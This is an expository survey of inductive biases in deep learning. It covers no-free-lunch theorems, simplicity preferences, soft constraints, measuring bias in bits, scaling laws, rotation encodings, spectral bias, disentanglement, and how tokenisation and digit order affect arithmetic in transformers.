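# Inductive biases in deep learning: how input format, built-in symmetry and additional data shape generalisation

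## What an inductive bias is and how it can be measured

An inductive bias is anything other than the task's training examples that makes a learning system prefer one solution over another that fits those examples equally well. One example is a built-in rule that moving a cat across a photograph should not change the label. Another is a tendency to fit smooth curves rather than jagged ones.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs match the known answers on a set of examples. The test error is the network's error on examples that were not used in training. A network may fit its training examples perfectly and still do badly on the test, which is called overfitting. A learner's hypothesis space is the set of all functions it could in principle output. Its sample efficiency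 is how few training examples it needs to reach a given accuracy. Inductive bias affects both sample efficiency and out-of-distribution generalisation, which is performance on inputs from a different source or range than the training data.

Designers can give a network a bias through its input format (a number whole or digit by digit, for instance), through symmetries built into its architecture, and through data from outside the task, such as a large body of text on which they train the network first. Other sources are optimisers, the procedures that adjust the weights, and regularisers, the penalties added to the training objective. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) also lists the starting weights, the loss function and the rule for stopping training early.

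### Why examples alone do not settle unseen cases

There are eight strings of three bits, such as 011, and 2⁸ = 256 functions that assign yes or no to each string. Suppose a learner is told that the answer is no for 000 and 001 and yes for 011 and 111. The other four strings could each have either answer, so 2⁴ = 16 functions fit these training examples. One of them is majority rule, which gives yes when at least two bits are ones. Another copies the middle bit. These two functions disagree on 010 and 101.

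Of the 16 functions consistent with the examples, eight give yes for the unseen string 010 and eight give no, and the same even split holds for every other unseen string. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the general point in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*: a learner that admits all functions and has no ground for choosing among the consistent ones can only repeat what it has memorised. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the count for any finite problem. With n inputs, k possible answers and m inputs already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions remain, and exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each answer at any unseen input.

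If we also assume that the answer depends only on how many ones the string contains, only 16 of the 256 functions remain, because there are four possible counts, each with two possible answers. The four training strings happen to contain zero, one, two and three ones, so only majority rule fits them, and four examples are enough to determine the answer for all eight strings.

If the assumption is false, the learner will make errors that no amount of data can fix. For example, the true rule might copy the middle bit. Every function in the learner's hypothesis space gives 001, 010 and 100 the same answer, but the true answers are no, yes and no. Even with all eight answers, the best function that depends only on the count gets two strings wrong, 010 and 101.

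Mitchell's argument concerns a learner with no bias, whereas Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learners with different biases and proved what is now called a no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely, given any two algorithms, each has the lower expected error outside the training set on as many target functions as the other. The three-bit case shows why. Whatever four answers a learner guesses for the unseen strings, one of the 16 surviving functions agrees with all four guesses, four agree with three, six with two, four with one, and one with none. Every learner therefore averages two right out of four, the same as tossing a coin. The theorem also implies that, averaged over all target functions, cross-validation, which selects the method that does best on held-back examples, does no better than selecting the method that does worst.

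The result depends heavily on that average, which gives every function equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through the theorem on the same 256 functions and object that equal weighting assumes a world in which examples carry no information about unseen cases. They argue that Wolpert never justified this assumption. They keep the weaker claim that every algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. This seems the right claim to keep. It means that every such learner needs a bias, but not that all biases are equally good in the actual world. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) similarly relates generalisation to how closely the algorithm aligns with the actual distribution of target functions, with closer alignment giving better generalisation.

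### A general preference for simple solutions

Every learner needs a bias, but Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that not every problem needs its own, because real data are far from uniformly random. They measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Unlike almost all datasets drawn uniformly at random, real datasets have descriptions much shorter than themselves. A learner that allows any function but favours those with short descriptions could therefore serve many unrelated tasks.

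In one of their experiments, they deliberately used a network unsuited to the data. They took tables of data, on subjects including flight delays and advertising clicks, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. They then trained a small convolutional network on these images. Convolutional networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related. Neighbouring pixels in these images were unrelated, yet the network generalised well, and a theoretical bound based only on how far the trained network could be compressed accounted for most of its performance. In another experiment, the probability that the language model GPT-3 assigned to number sequences fell exponentially as their complexity rose. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights produced simple sequences far more often than expected by chance.

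These results establish that networks favour simple functions and that they generalise, but it is harder to show that the first causes the second. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) came closer in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* by varying the strength of the preference. They used functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 strings of seven bits, of which there are 2¹²⁸. They trained networks on 64 of the strings and tested them on the other 64. In one type of network, widening the spread of the random starting weights weakens the preference for simple functions. Networks with the weaker preference generalised much worse on simple targets, and both kinds did poorly on very complex ones. A learner that picked at random among the functions fitting the training data did no better than chance on any target.

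The weak point in the argument is the word "simple", because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can present any preference as a preference for simplicity by choosing a suitable language. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, adds that the complexities of a single sequence under two universal languages can differ by any amount. In the three-bit example, majority rule is very short in a language with an instruction for counting ones, but copying the middle bit is shorter in a language that addresses bits by position. Past success with one language is no independent justification for using it either, since Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same counting argument applies to learning a bias from many tasks.

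Still, the experimental results hold for ordinary networks and data, which is enough to refute the idea that each problem requires a hand-made learner. They don't show how much a task-specific bias would add. Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend a universal preference for short programs, concede that a learner with this preference can perform far worse than a specialised method that uses background information.

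### Hard and soft constraints

The rule that only the number of ones may matter is a hard constraint because it excludes 240 of the 256 functions. A soft constraint makes some functions less preferred without excluding any. A learner with the soft version would also choose majority rule after the four training examples. If it then saw that 010 gives yes, it could switch from majority rule to one of the eight functions that still fit. After seeing all eight examples, it would be right on every input.

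Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses polynomials to argue for soft constraints. The textbook way to avoid overfitting is to restrict the polynomial to a low order, such as a quadratic. Wilson instead allows a high order and adds a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ² to the training loss, where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1, so higher powers are penalised more heavily. This favours a line when the data lie on one, but still allows higher powers when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. In tests on three problems of different complexity, a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty of this kind matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every training-set size.

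Wilson's standard example of a hard bias is the convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position of an image and has no weights that would let it do otherwise. Wilson considers such restrictions unnecessary and arguably undesirable. Some of the evidence comes from residual pathway priors, a method that adds an unconstrained path beside a symmetric one and penalises use of the unconstrained path. On molecules, whose properties do not change under rotation, this soft bias did about as well as a network with exact rotational symmetry, and it did much better where the symmetry held only approximately.

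There is also a mathematical reason why a very large hypothesis space need not cause overfitting. Give every hypothesis h a weight P(h) before seeing any data, with the weights summing to at most one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

true error ≤ training error + Δ · √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ],

where Δ is the range of possible errors. The number of hypotheses appears nowhere in the bound. What counts is the weight that the chosen one received in advance, and a hard constraint is the special case in which the excluded hypotheses get no weight at all. For a fixed guarantee, the number of examples grows in proportion to ln(1/P(h)), apart from the δ term, so weight placed in advance on the right function substitutes directly for data. The formula gives no help in deciding where to put the weight.

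### Measuring bias in bits

In *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024) measure how much inductive bias a task requires. They take the candidate solutions that fit the training data and compute the negative logarithm of the share whose test error is at or below a chosen target. In the three-bit example, 16 functions fit the training data and only one is correct on every input, so the task requires −log₂(1/16) = 4 bits of inductive bias. The assumption about counting ones supplies those 4 bits. The training examples had already supplied another 4 by cutting 256 functions to 16.

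The number of bits required depends on the target accuracy and the hypothesis space. If one mistake on the four unseen strings is acceptable, five of the 16 functions qualify and the requirement drops to about 1.7 bits. If the hypothesis space contains only functions of the count, the only function that fits the training data is the correct one, so the requirement is zero.

Nobody can list every candidate for a real task, so Boopathy and colleagues sampled them. They sampled one hypothesis space by training many copies of a nine-layer fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, with different random starting weights and data orders. They sampled the other by drawing functions from a Gaussian kernel space, a much broader family that assumes little beyond smoothness. Few or none of the samples reached the target error, so the team fitted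 a curve to the distribution of test errors and used its far tail to estimate the share of hypotheses that would.

| Task | Bits required, kernel space | Bits required, network space |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing an inverted pendulum | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot (new characters, one example each) | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

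On this measure, simply using a neural network supplies over 2,500 bits of inductive bias, which is most of what digit recognition needs. Omniglot is the exception, because the learner must classify characters from a single example of each and a plain network has little built-in bias that helps with this.

The team also converted published error rates for particular architectures into bits, within the network space. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the convolutional network AlexNet scored 67.5 bits and the later DenseNet 507.1. On Omniglot, methods designed to learn from few examples scored between 1,400 and 2,500. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 most architectures scored zero, which would mean that random samples from the reference space did at least as well. These zeros are suspect because plain fully connected networks usually classify CIFAR-10 photographs much worse than AlexNet does.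 One possible cause is that the fitted curve describes squared errors, while the published figures are misclassification rates.

Even a perfect estimate would give two architectures with the same test error the same number of bits, whatever assumptions produced that error. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) makes this criticism of single-number measures, which cannot be used to test competing explanations of where a bias comes from. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), the field still lacks descriptors for comparing two architectures precisely without training and testing both.

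### Learning curves and power laws

In practice, then, researchers mostly compare biases by their learning curves, which plot test error against the number of training examples. Reading two curves at the same height gives the difference in sample efficiency directly. Over a wide range many such curves follow a power law,

error = E + A · m⁻ᵅ,

where m is the number of examples, E a floor that more data cannot lower, A a coefficient and α the scaling exponent. Subtract the floor, plot both axes on logarithmic scales, and the curve becomes a straight line with slope −α. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that this is a local empirical fit and that the slope can differ from one regime to another.

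In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of the data that roughly doubled in size at each step. The error above its floor fell as a power of dataset size, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. At an exponent of 0.5, halving this error takes four times the data. At 0.35 it takes about seven times, and at 0.07 about 20,000 times. Better architectures lowered the error at every dataset size but left the exponent unchanged.

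A bias that changes only the coefficient therefore has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a constant, which can be very large when the exponent is small. If a bias raises the exponent, the equivalent multiple grows with the dataset. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the details of data and architecture affect only the coefficients in current language models. They attribute the data exponent, which they put at one third, to the softmax function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. Two earlier fits to one family of models, Chinchilla, gave exponents of 0.28 and 0.37, which are consistent with one third but also with other nearby values.

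The rival and more common view is that the exponent comes from the data. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives it for a learner that must master many separate situations. If K situations are equally common, the unmastered share after D examples is e^(−D/K), which falls exponentially rather than as a power law. If the k-th most common situation has a frequency proportional to k^−(1+β), the share falls as a power law with exponent β/(1+β), which is one half when β is 1. On this view, a bias might change the exponent by changing which situations count as the same. Liu and Gore's fits to language models do not rule this out for other kinds of task.

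## How the encoding of continuous quantities affects learning

Two encodings can carry the same information and still differ greatly in how easy they are to learn. Suppose a network must estimate an object's heading from a photograph. Headings of 359° and 1° are two degrees apart and produce nearly identical photographs, but the numbers differ by 358. If the network instead outputs the cosine and sine of the angle, from which the angle is easy to recover, the two answers are about 0.035 apart.

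More training does not eliminate the large errors caused by encoding a rotation as a single angle. Networks normally compute continuous functions, so a tiny change in the input cannot make the output jump. Xiang and Li (2020), in *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, prove that any continuous function from 2D rotations to a single angle is wrong by 180° for at least one rotation. As an object makes one full turn, the true angle rises from 0° to 360°, but the network's output returns to its starting value because the first and last images are the same. The difference between the true angle and the output therefore changes by 360°, so at some point it must equal 180° or an equivalent value such as −180°.

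### Rotations in three dimensions

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, had already studied such jumps in encodings of 3D rotations, which networks estimate when they locate objects or animate human figures. They call an encoding continuous if the map from rotations to codes has no jumps. Euler angles, which describe a rotation as three successive turns about set axes, have the same jump as the plain angle. Unit quaternions, lists of four numbers whose squares sum to one, have a different problem because q and −q describe the same rotation, so an encoding has to choose between them. One full turn about an axis takes the quaternion smoothly from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (−1, 0, 0, 0), so any rule for choosing the sign must jump somewhere.

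A continuous encoding of 3D rotations needs at least five numbers. An encoding with d numbers is continuous if it maps the space of rotations into d-dimensional space without tearing it or sending two rotations to the same point. One number is too few for 2D rotations because they form a circle, which cannot be mapped into a line this way. The space of 3D rotations has the same shape as the set of all lines through the origin in four dimensions, and topologists had already shown that this set can be mapped this way into five dimensions but not four.

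Zhou and colleagues built encodings with five and six numbers. The six-number version starts from the 3×3 rotation matrix, whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length one, and simply drops the third column. In the other direction, the network outputs any two vectors a₁ and a₂, and a fixed formula turns them into a rotation:

b₁ = a₁ / ‖a₁‖

b₂ = c / ‖c‖, where c = a₂ − (b₁·a₂)b₁

b₃ = b₁ × b₂

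The first step scales a₁ to length one, giving b₁. The second removes the part of a₂ that points along b₁ and rescales what is left. The cross product of the two resulting vectors gives the third column. The procedure fails only if a₁ or a₂ is zero or the two are parallel.

Zhou and colleagues first trained a small network to take a rotation matrix and output the same rotation in each encoding. On 100,000 test rotations, the five- and six-number encodings never erred by more than 2°. With quaternions, Euler angles and axis-angle encodings (an axis and the angle turned around it), most errors were below 25°, but some reached 180°. In a harder task, a network had to estimate the rotation between two point clouds, which are sets of 3D points, sampled from model aeroplanes. About 95% of errors were under 5° with six numbers, whereas about 10% were over 25° with Euler angles. The full nine-number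 matrix is also continuous, but it did worse than the six-number encoding. They suspect this is because they turned its output into a valid rotation only after training.

*On Representation of 3D Rotation in the Context of Deep Learning* (Pravdová, Gajdošech and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with a standard image network and 8,000 rendered training pictures of an asymmetric object. One test set had the same distribution of rotations as the training set. Another contained only rotations within 50° of a chosen one, all of which the training set left out. The table gives each encoding's lowest mean error across the loss functions tested.

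| Encoding | Continuous | Error, same distribution | Error, left-out region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six numbers | Yes | 1.99° | 5.90° |
| Five numbers | Yes | 2.41° | 7.49° |
| Axis-angle, four numbers | No | 3.46° | 7.94° |
| Quaternion | No | 5.27° | 22.43° |
| Euler angles | No | 9.82° | 18.45° |

The encoding clearly affects out-of-distribution generalisation here, but continuity is only part of the reason. The four-number axis-angle code is discontinuous but almost matches the five-number code in the left-out region. With another loss function, its error on the first test was 28.51° instead of 3.46°. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

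Xiang and Li raise the more basic objection that a continuous output encoding is not enough when the input is symmetric. They tested a network that ignores the order of the points on a point cloud that looks the same after a half-turn about any of three perpendicular axes. Four different rotations of this cloud produce the same input, and any of the four counts as correct. If the cloud is turned gradually through one of these half-turns, the input returns to where it started, so the network's answer must return too. But an answer that followed the cloud correctly would end at a different one of the four rotations. The network's answer must therefore be wrong somewhere along the way, whatever the encoding. When rotations were encoded as six numbers, the largest error in their tests was 3.7° on an asymmetric cloud and 115.6° on the symmetric one.

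Their remedy is to give the network four outputs and a classifier that picks one for each input. Each output can then be wrong in a different region, and the unavoidable jump happens when the classifier switches between outputs. This made the choice of encoding matter much less. The largest error on the symmetric cloud fell to 3.1° with four six-number outputs and to 4.8° with four quaternion outputs.

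### Spectral bias and Fourier features

Networks are slow to learn functions that vary quickly, even when those functions have no jumps. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles across the input range. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest, a tendency they called spectral bias. "Frequency" here means how rapidly the output changes as the input changes, not the amount of fine detail in an image.

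The bias is useful when the rapidly varying part of the target is noise. Rahaman and colleagues added rapidly varying noise to the training labels of handwritten digits and measured the error against clean labels on other digits. The error fell early in training, when the network had fitted the true labels but not yet the noise, and then rose.

The usual explanation comes from the theory of very wide networks trained in very small steps. Such a network behaves like kernel regression, a method that predicts from a weighted sum of the training answers, using a measure of similarity between inputs. For networks this measure is the neural tangent kernel. The training error splits into separate components, and after t steps component i has shrunk by a factor of about

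e^(−ηλᵢt),

where η is the step size and λᵢ is the component's eigenvalue, a number that depends on the architecture and the inputs. A component with an eigenvalue a thousand times smaller needs a thousand times as many steps to shrink by the same factor. In ordinary networks the eigenvalues fall steeply as frequency rises, so the fastest components may never be learned in practice.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, prove that training splits up in this way and that smoother patterns are easier to learn when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) extends the theory to unseen inputs and to deep networks with convolutional layers, but still only for very wide networks. Ordinary image classifiers also show the bias, but Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs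 (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found that changes that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to make the learned function vary faster overall, though more slowly near the examples of each class.

The frequency of a target function depends on how the input is encoded, so a designer can change it by re-encoding the input. A wave with 50 cycles is hard to learn from position x alone, but if the network also receives sin(2π·50x), it only has to copy that input.

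Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, turned this into a general method. In its simplest form, the method replaces a position v with

γ(v) = [cos(2πb₁·v), sin(2πb₁·v), …, cos(2πbₘ·v), sin(2πbₘ·v)],

where the designer draws the entries of each frequency vector bⱼ at random from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The (cosine, sine) code for an angle is the special case with one frequency. Multiplying the codes of two positions entry by entry and adding up gives Σ cos(2πbⱼ·(v₁ − v₂)). This depends only on the offset between the positions, so the resulting kernel treats all parts of an image alike.

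The frequency scale σ controls how close two positions must be to count as similar. If σ is too small, the network cannot fit fine detail and produces a blurred image. If it is too large, the network treats even neighbouring positions as unrelated, so it fits the training points but predicts poorly between them. In tests on one-dimensional signals, σ alone predicted the test error, and drawing the frequencies from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one made almost no difference.

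Tancik and colleagues then trained networks to output the colour of a pixel from its position, using a quarter of an image's pixels for training and the rest for testing. They also reconstructed 3D brain scans from a sparse set of simulated MRI measurements. The scores below are in decibels, and a score ten decibels higher means the squared error is a tenth as large.

| Input encoding | Natural images | Images of text | 3D MRI |
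|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 19.32 | 18.40 | 26.14 |
| One frequency per axis | 21.71 | 20.48 | 28.58 |
| Regularly spaced frequencies along each axis | 24.95 | 27.57 | 32.23 |
| Random frequencies in all directions | 25.57 | 30.47 | 34.51 |

Encoding position with random frequencies cut the squared error roughly fourfold on natural images and sixteenfold on images of text, which have many sharp edges, compared with giving the network position alone. The gain depends on σ, the spread of the frequencies, which was tuned for each task on separate signals of the same kind, so the encoding also brings in some information from additional data. Training the frequencies together with the network's weights did not improve performance.

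### Matching the encoding to the architecture

An encoding that suits one architecture may not suit another. Cazenavette and Lucey (2021) tested this in *On the Bias Against Inductive Biases* by combining three encodings of pixel values with three types of network. Each colour channel of a pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255. The first encoding rescales this number to between −1 and 1, which preserves relative distances. The second, a one-hot code, treats the 256 values as unrelated symbols. The network learns a vector for each, as language models do for tokens, so 120 is initially no more similar to 121 than to 255. The third uses random Fourier features of the value, which make nearby values similar and distant ones unrelated.

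Cazenavette and Lucey trained convolutional networks, transformers and mixers to fill in missing pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs, then measured how well a linear classifier could recognise the objects from each layer's activity. A transformer combines information from all positions using weights it computes from their content, whereas a mixer uses fixed learned weights for each position.

Convolutional networks did best overall and transformers worst. Among networks equally good at filling in pixels, rescaled values generally gave the best classification and the one-hot code the worst. But in the six-block mixer, Fourier features beat the rescaled values at every layer, and in the six-block transformer, the one-hot code was best at every layer except the last. The single best network also used the one-hot code. In convolutional networks, the learned vectors for neighbouring pixel values became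 similar again, but in transformers they stayed close to random.

These networks are small and were trained on one small dataset, so the pairings of encoding and architecture may not carry over to larger networks or datasets. But the results show that a ranking of encodings found with one architecture does not necessarily hold for another.

### Separating the factors of variation

The pixels of a photograph mix an object's shape, colour and position. A disentangled representation gives each of these factors its own part of the code, so changing the colour alters only the colour part. Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022) favour such codes. In *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, they compare a good representation to decimal numerals, which made many calculations easier without adding information. Ten shapes, ten colours and ten positions make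 1,000 combinations but only 30 separate values. A learner that handled each factor separately might therefore need far fewer examples and generalise to combinations it had never seen.

Many researchers hoped to obtain such codes from unlabelled images alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. Suppose that an object's size z₁ and brightness z₂ vary independently and follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. Now define

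u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These two quantities are also independent and follow the same bell curve, but each mixes size with brightness. A model built on u₁ and u₂ can generate exactly the same images with the same frequencies as one built on z₁ and z₂, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which pair is right. The theorem shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any two or more independent continuous factors, whatever their distributions.

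Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. To test sample efficiency, they divided a classifier's accuracy after 100 labelled examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Models with better-separated factors did not reliably score higher.

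This is weak evidence against disentanglement because, as Locatello and colleagues note, few of the models separated the factors well. The ratio would also not show a benefit that raised both accuracies by the same proportion. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), concludes more cautiously that better separation does not "necessarily" reduce the number of examples needed.

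The evidence on whether disentanglement helps models generalise to new combinations is also mixed. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) cites some studies that found no consistent link and others that found gains in specific settings. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship as unclear.

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of imperfect separation by supplying perfectly separated factors as input. The networks received x and y coordinates through separate units and had to draw a blurred spot at that position. The training set included every x value and every y value but no spots in a central square. Given coordinates inside that square, the networks typically drew several spots, superimposing training images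 that shared the x or the y coordinate. Layer-by-layer measurements showed that the networks had gradually mixed the two coordinates. When the team modified the architecture or chose training data to make the networks draw each coordinate separately as a pattern of pixels, the networks handled the new combinations well and needed little data.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what structure a representation must have if a model handles new combinations of concepts. In the models they consider, a linear classifier predicts each concept, such as "cat" or "red", from the representation. They require these classifiers to be right on every combination after training on only some, and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set was used. For yes-or-no concepts and standard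 training, they prove that the representation must be a sum of one vector per concept, with the directions for different concepts at right angles. Ten such concepts have 1,024 combinations, but a permitted training set can contain just eleven, made up of one starting combination and ten others that each change a single concept.

The large image models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO partly have this structure, and models that come closer to it tend to do better on unseen combinations. This is only a correlation. Uselis and colleagues also acknowledge that requiring identical probabilities is an idealisation. Their result is compatible with the failures that Liang and colleagues observed, because a linear classifier reads the factors directly, whereas the drawing networks had many layers that could mix them again.

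## How tokens, digit order and positions affect learning

A language model reads text and whole numbers as tokens, and the choice of tokens is a bias. Some models have a single token for 347, while others read it as the tokens 3, 4 and 7. Whole-number tokens work like the one-hot code for pixel values, so they don't show that 347 and 348 share two digits. A model that reads digits can reuse what it learns about 7 + 5 in every sum where those digits line up. But it has to learn which digits line up, and it must write the digits of its answer in some order.

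### Carries and digit order

Language models write one token at a time. Suppose a model must add 347 and 285 and write the answer, 632, with the highest digit first. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so to write the 6 the model must account for a carry from the tens column, which it has not written yet. Here 4 + 8 is enough to produce the carry, but in other sums the carry starts further to the right. For example, 347 + 252 is 599 and 347 + 253 is 600, so changing the last digit of the question can change the first digit of the answer.

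With the lowest digit first, the model writes 2, 3, 6. It adds 7 + 5 = 12, writes 2 and carries 1. Then 4 + 8 + 1 = 13 gives 3 and another carry, and 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The model doesn't write the carries down, but it can recover each one from the column before. Two digits that add up to 10 or more always carry, and two that add up to 8 or less never do. If they add up to 9, there was a carry only if the answer digit in that column is 0 rather than 9.

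Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* that any addition procedure needs all the digits of both numbers from the start if it writes the highest digit first. They trained a transformer with 10.6 million weights to add numbers of up to three digits. With answers in the usual order, accuracy levelled off at just over 85%, even with 10,000 training examples. With answers written lowest digit first, the model went from failing to adding almost perfectly between 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

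The comparison does not fully isolate digit order, because only the reversed examples had a marker symbol at each end, and Lee and colleagues had found that such markers help. But reversing the answers also reduced the number of examples needed in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), where all numbers have a fixed length. That paper suggests a further reason why reversal helps. During training, a model normally sees the correct earlier digits when it predicts the next one, and leading digits give hints about later ones. If two one-digit numbers add up to 10 or more, for example, the second digit of the sum is probably small, because nine pairs give 10 and only one gives 18. A model may come to rely on such hints instead of learning to add. Hiding the correct earlier digits during training reduced the number of examples needed for the usual order, though it still needed slightly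 more than the reversed order.

Linear algebra partly explains the sudden jump in accuracy. Each entry in an addition table is a row number plus a column number, so a modest share of the entries determines the rest. On sums of two-digit numbers, a standard algorithm for completing such tables and the transformer both began to succeed at about 1,500 examples. The algorithm cannot fill in a row with no entries, but the transformer could add numbers that were missing from its training data. When Lee and colleagues left out 500 numbers, its accuracy stayed above 99.9% with answers written in reverse digit order. It was much worse at applying what it had learned about a digit in one column to another column. When no training number ended in 5, accuracy on sums with numbers ending in 5 fell to 66%.

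### Whole numbers or single digits

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that whole-number tokens make addition harder because of how the model writes numbers, not how it reads them. A model trains on one prediction per output token. When each digit is a token, a three-digit answer takes three predictions with ten options each, and each prediction has its own error signal. When the whole number is one token, the answer takes one prediction with a thousand options, and the model gets no partial credit for getting two of the three digits right.

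To separate the two effects, they trained four-layer transformers with about 3.4 million weights on sums of up to 999, using digits or whole numbers for the input and, independently, for the output. They wrote digits with the units first. They trained each of the four designs with 18 combinations of training settings and ten random seeds per combination, for a total of 720 models.

At the setting Baeumel and colleagues chose for their main comparison, designs with the same output format had similar training curves, whatever their input format. Digit output led to fast, reliable learning, while runs with whole-number output often failed to converge. The researchers conclude that the output format causes the difference and that the input format hardly matters.

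Their accuracy figures support a different conclusion. The table gives the share of sums with every digit correct, averaged over the five best saved models of each design.

| | Digit output | Whole-number output |
|---|---|---|
| Digit input | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Whole-number input | 0.986 | 0.853 |

The table is almost symmetric, so the input format matters as well as the output format. On this measure, using digits on just one side works almost as well as using them on both. Switching either side to whole numbers lowers the score by between one and one and a half percentage points, while switching both lowers it by nearly 15.

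The table is consistent with the training curves, because it covers only the best models, while the curves cover all ten seeds. But the curves come from a single learning rate, 0.0001, and the best models of both mixed designs all came from runs at 0.001. Some of the difference between the curves may therefore arise because the learning rate suits some designs better than others. Each run also processed about 51 million examples, roughly a hundred times the number of possible sums, so the experiment measures how reliably training succeeds rather than how few examples it needs.

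A second version of the experiment, which put the highest digit first, supports the output explanation better. The best models with digit output all scored 1.000, whether the input was digits or whole numbers. The best models with whole-number output averaged about 0.96 with digit input and 0.90 with whole-number input.

Baeumel and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the answer's digits from the network's internal activity at the equals sign, just before it answers. With whole-number output, all three digits were readable by the last layer, as expected when the network is about to choose the whole answer. With digit output and the lowest digit first, only the first digit was readable. With the highest digit first, the second digit was also partly readable, which is consistent with the need to work out carries before writing the first digit. The classifiers got this second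 digit right 29% of the time with digit input and 69% with whole-number input, so the input format affects what the network computes even when the output format is the same. The evidence supports an effect of output tokens, but it does not support the claim that input tokens hardly matter.

Tokenisation can distort comparisons between models. Llama 3 has tokens for multi-digit numbers, whereas Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 give each digit its own token. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 83 compared models of both kinds without mentioning the difference.

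### The order in which networks learn digits

Reversed answers let a network use the school method of addition, but the network does not necessarily learn the way a pupil would. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained a transformer of the same size as Lee and colleagues' on a million sums of four numbers below 1,000, and tracked the error on each digit of the answer. The network learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units, whether the answers were written in the usual order, in reverse or in either of two scrambled orders. A network ten times larger and a pretrained model with a billion weights learned the digits in the same order.

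Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that networks first learn the correlations that are easiest to find. If one of the four numbers has a high hundreds digit, the sum is likely to have a higher thousands digit, so that input digit is useful by itself. The units digit of one number doesn't by itself help predict the units digit of the answer, because the other three numbers make all ten values equally likely. It becomes useful once the network has some information about the carry from the units column. With only two numbers, for example, if one ends in 4 and the units column carries, the other must end in 6, 7, 8 or 9, so the answer ends in 0, 1, 2 or 3. On this account, learning the higher digits gives the network information about carries that makes the lower digits learnable.

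They tested this by removing the training signal for the thousands digit while leaving the correct answers in place. In the reversed format the thousands digit comes last, so the network doesn't need it to write the others. Yet the error on the other three digits stayed near 90%, which is what guessing would give. Replacing the units digits with random ones did not stop the network from learning the higher digits. The dependence was weaker in the usual format. With the hundreds digits randomised, the network still learned the tens and units, but took about five times as long.

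The usual order also led to faster learning overall in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who measured learning by the number of examples rather than the number of training steps. Lee and colleagues used at most 10,000 examples with two numbers per sum, while Zhao and colleagues used a million examples with four numbers per sum. Reversing the digits may well reduce the number of examples needed when they are scarce without speeding up training when they are plentiful.

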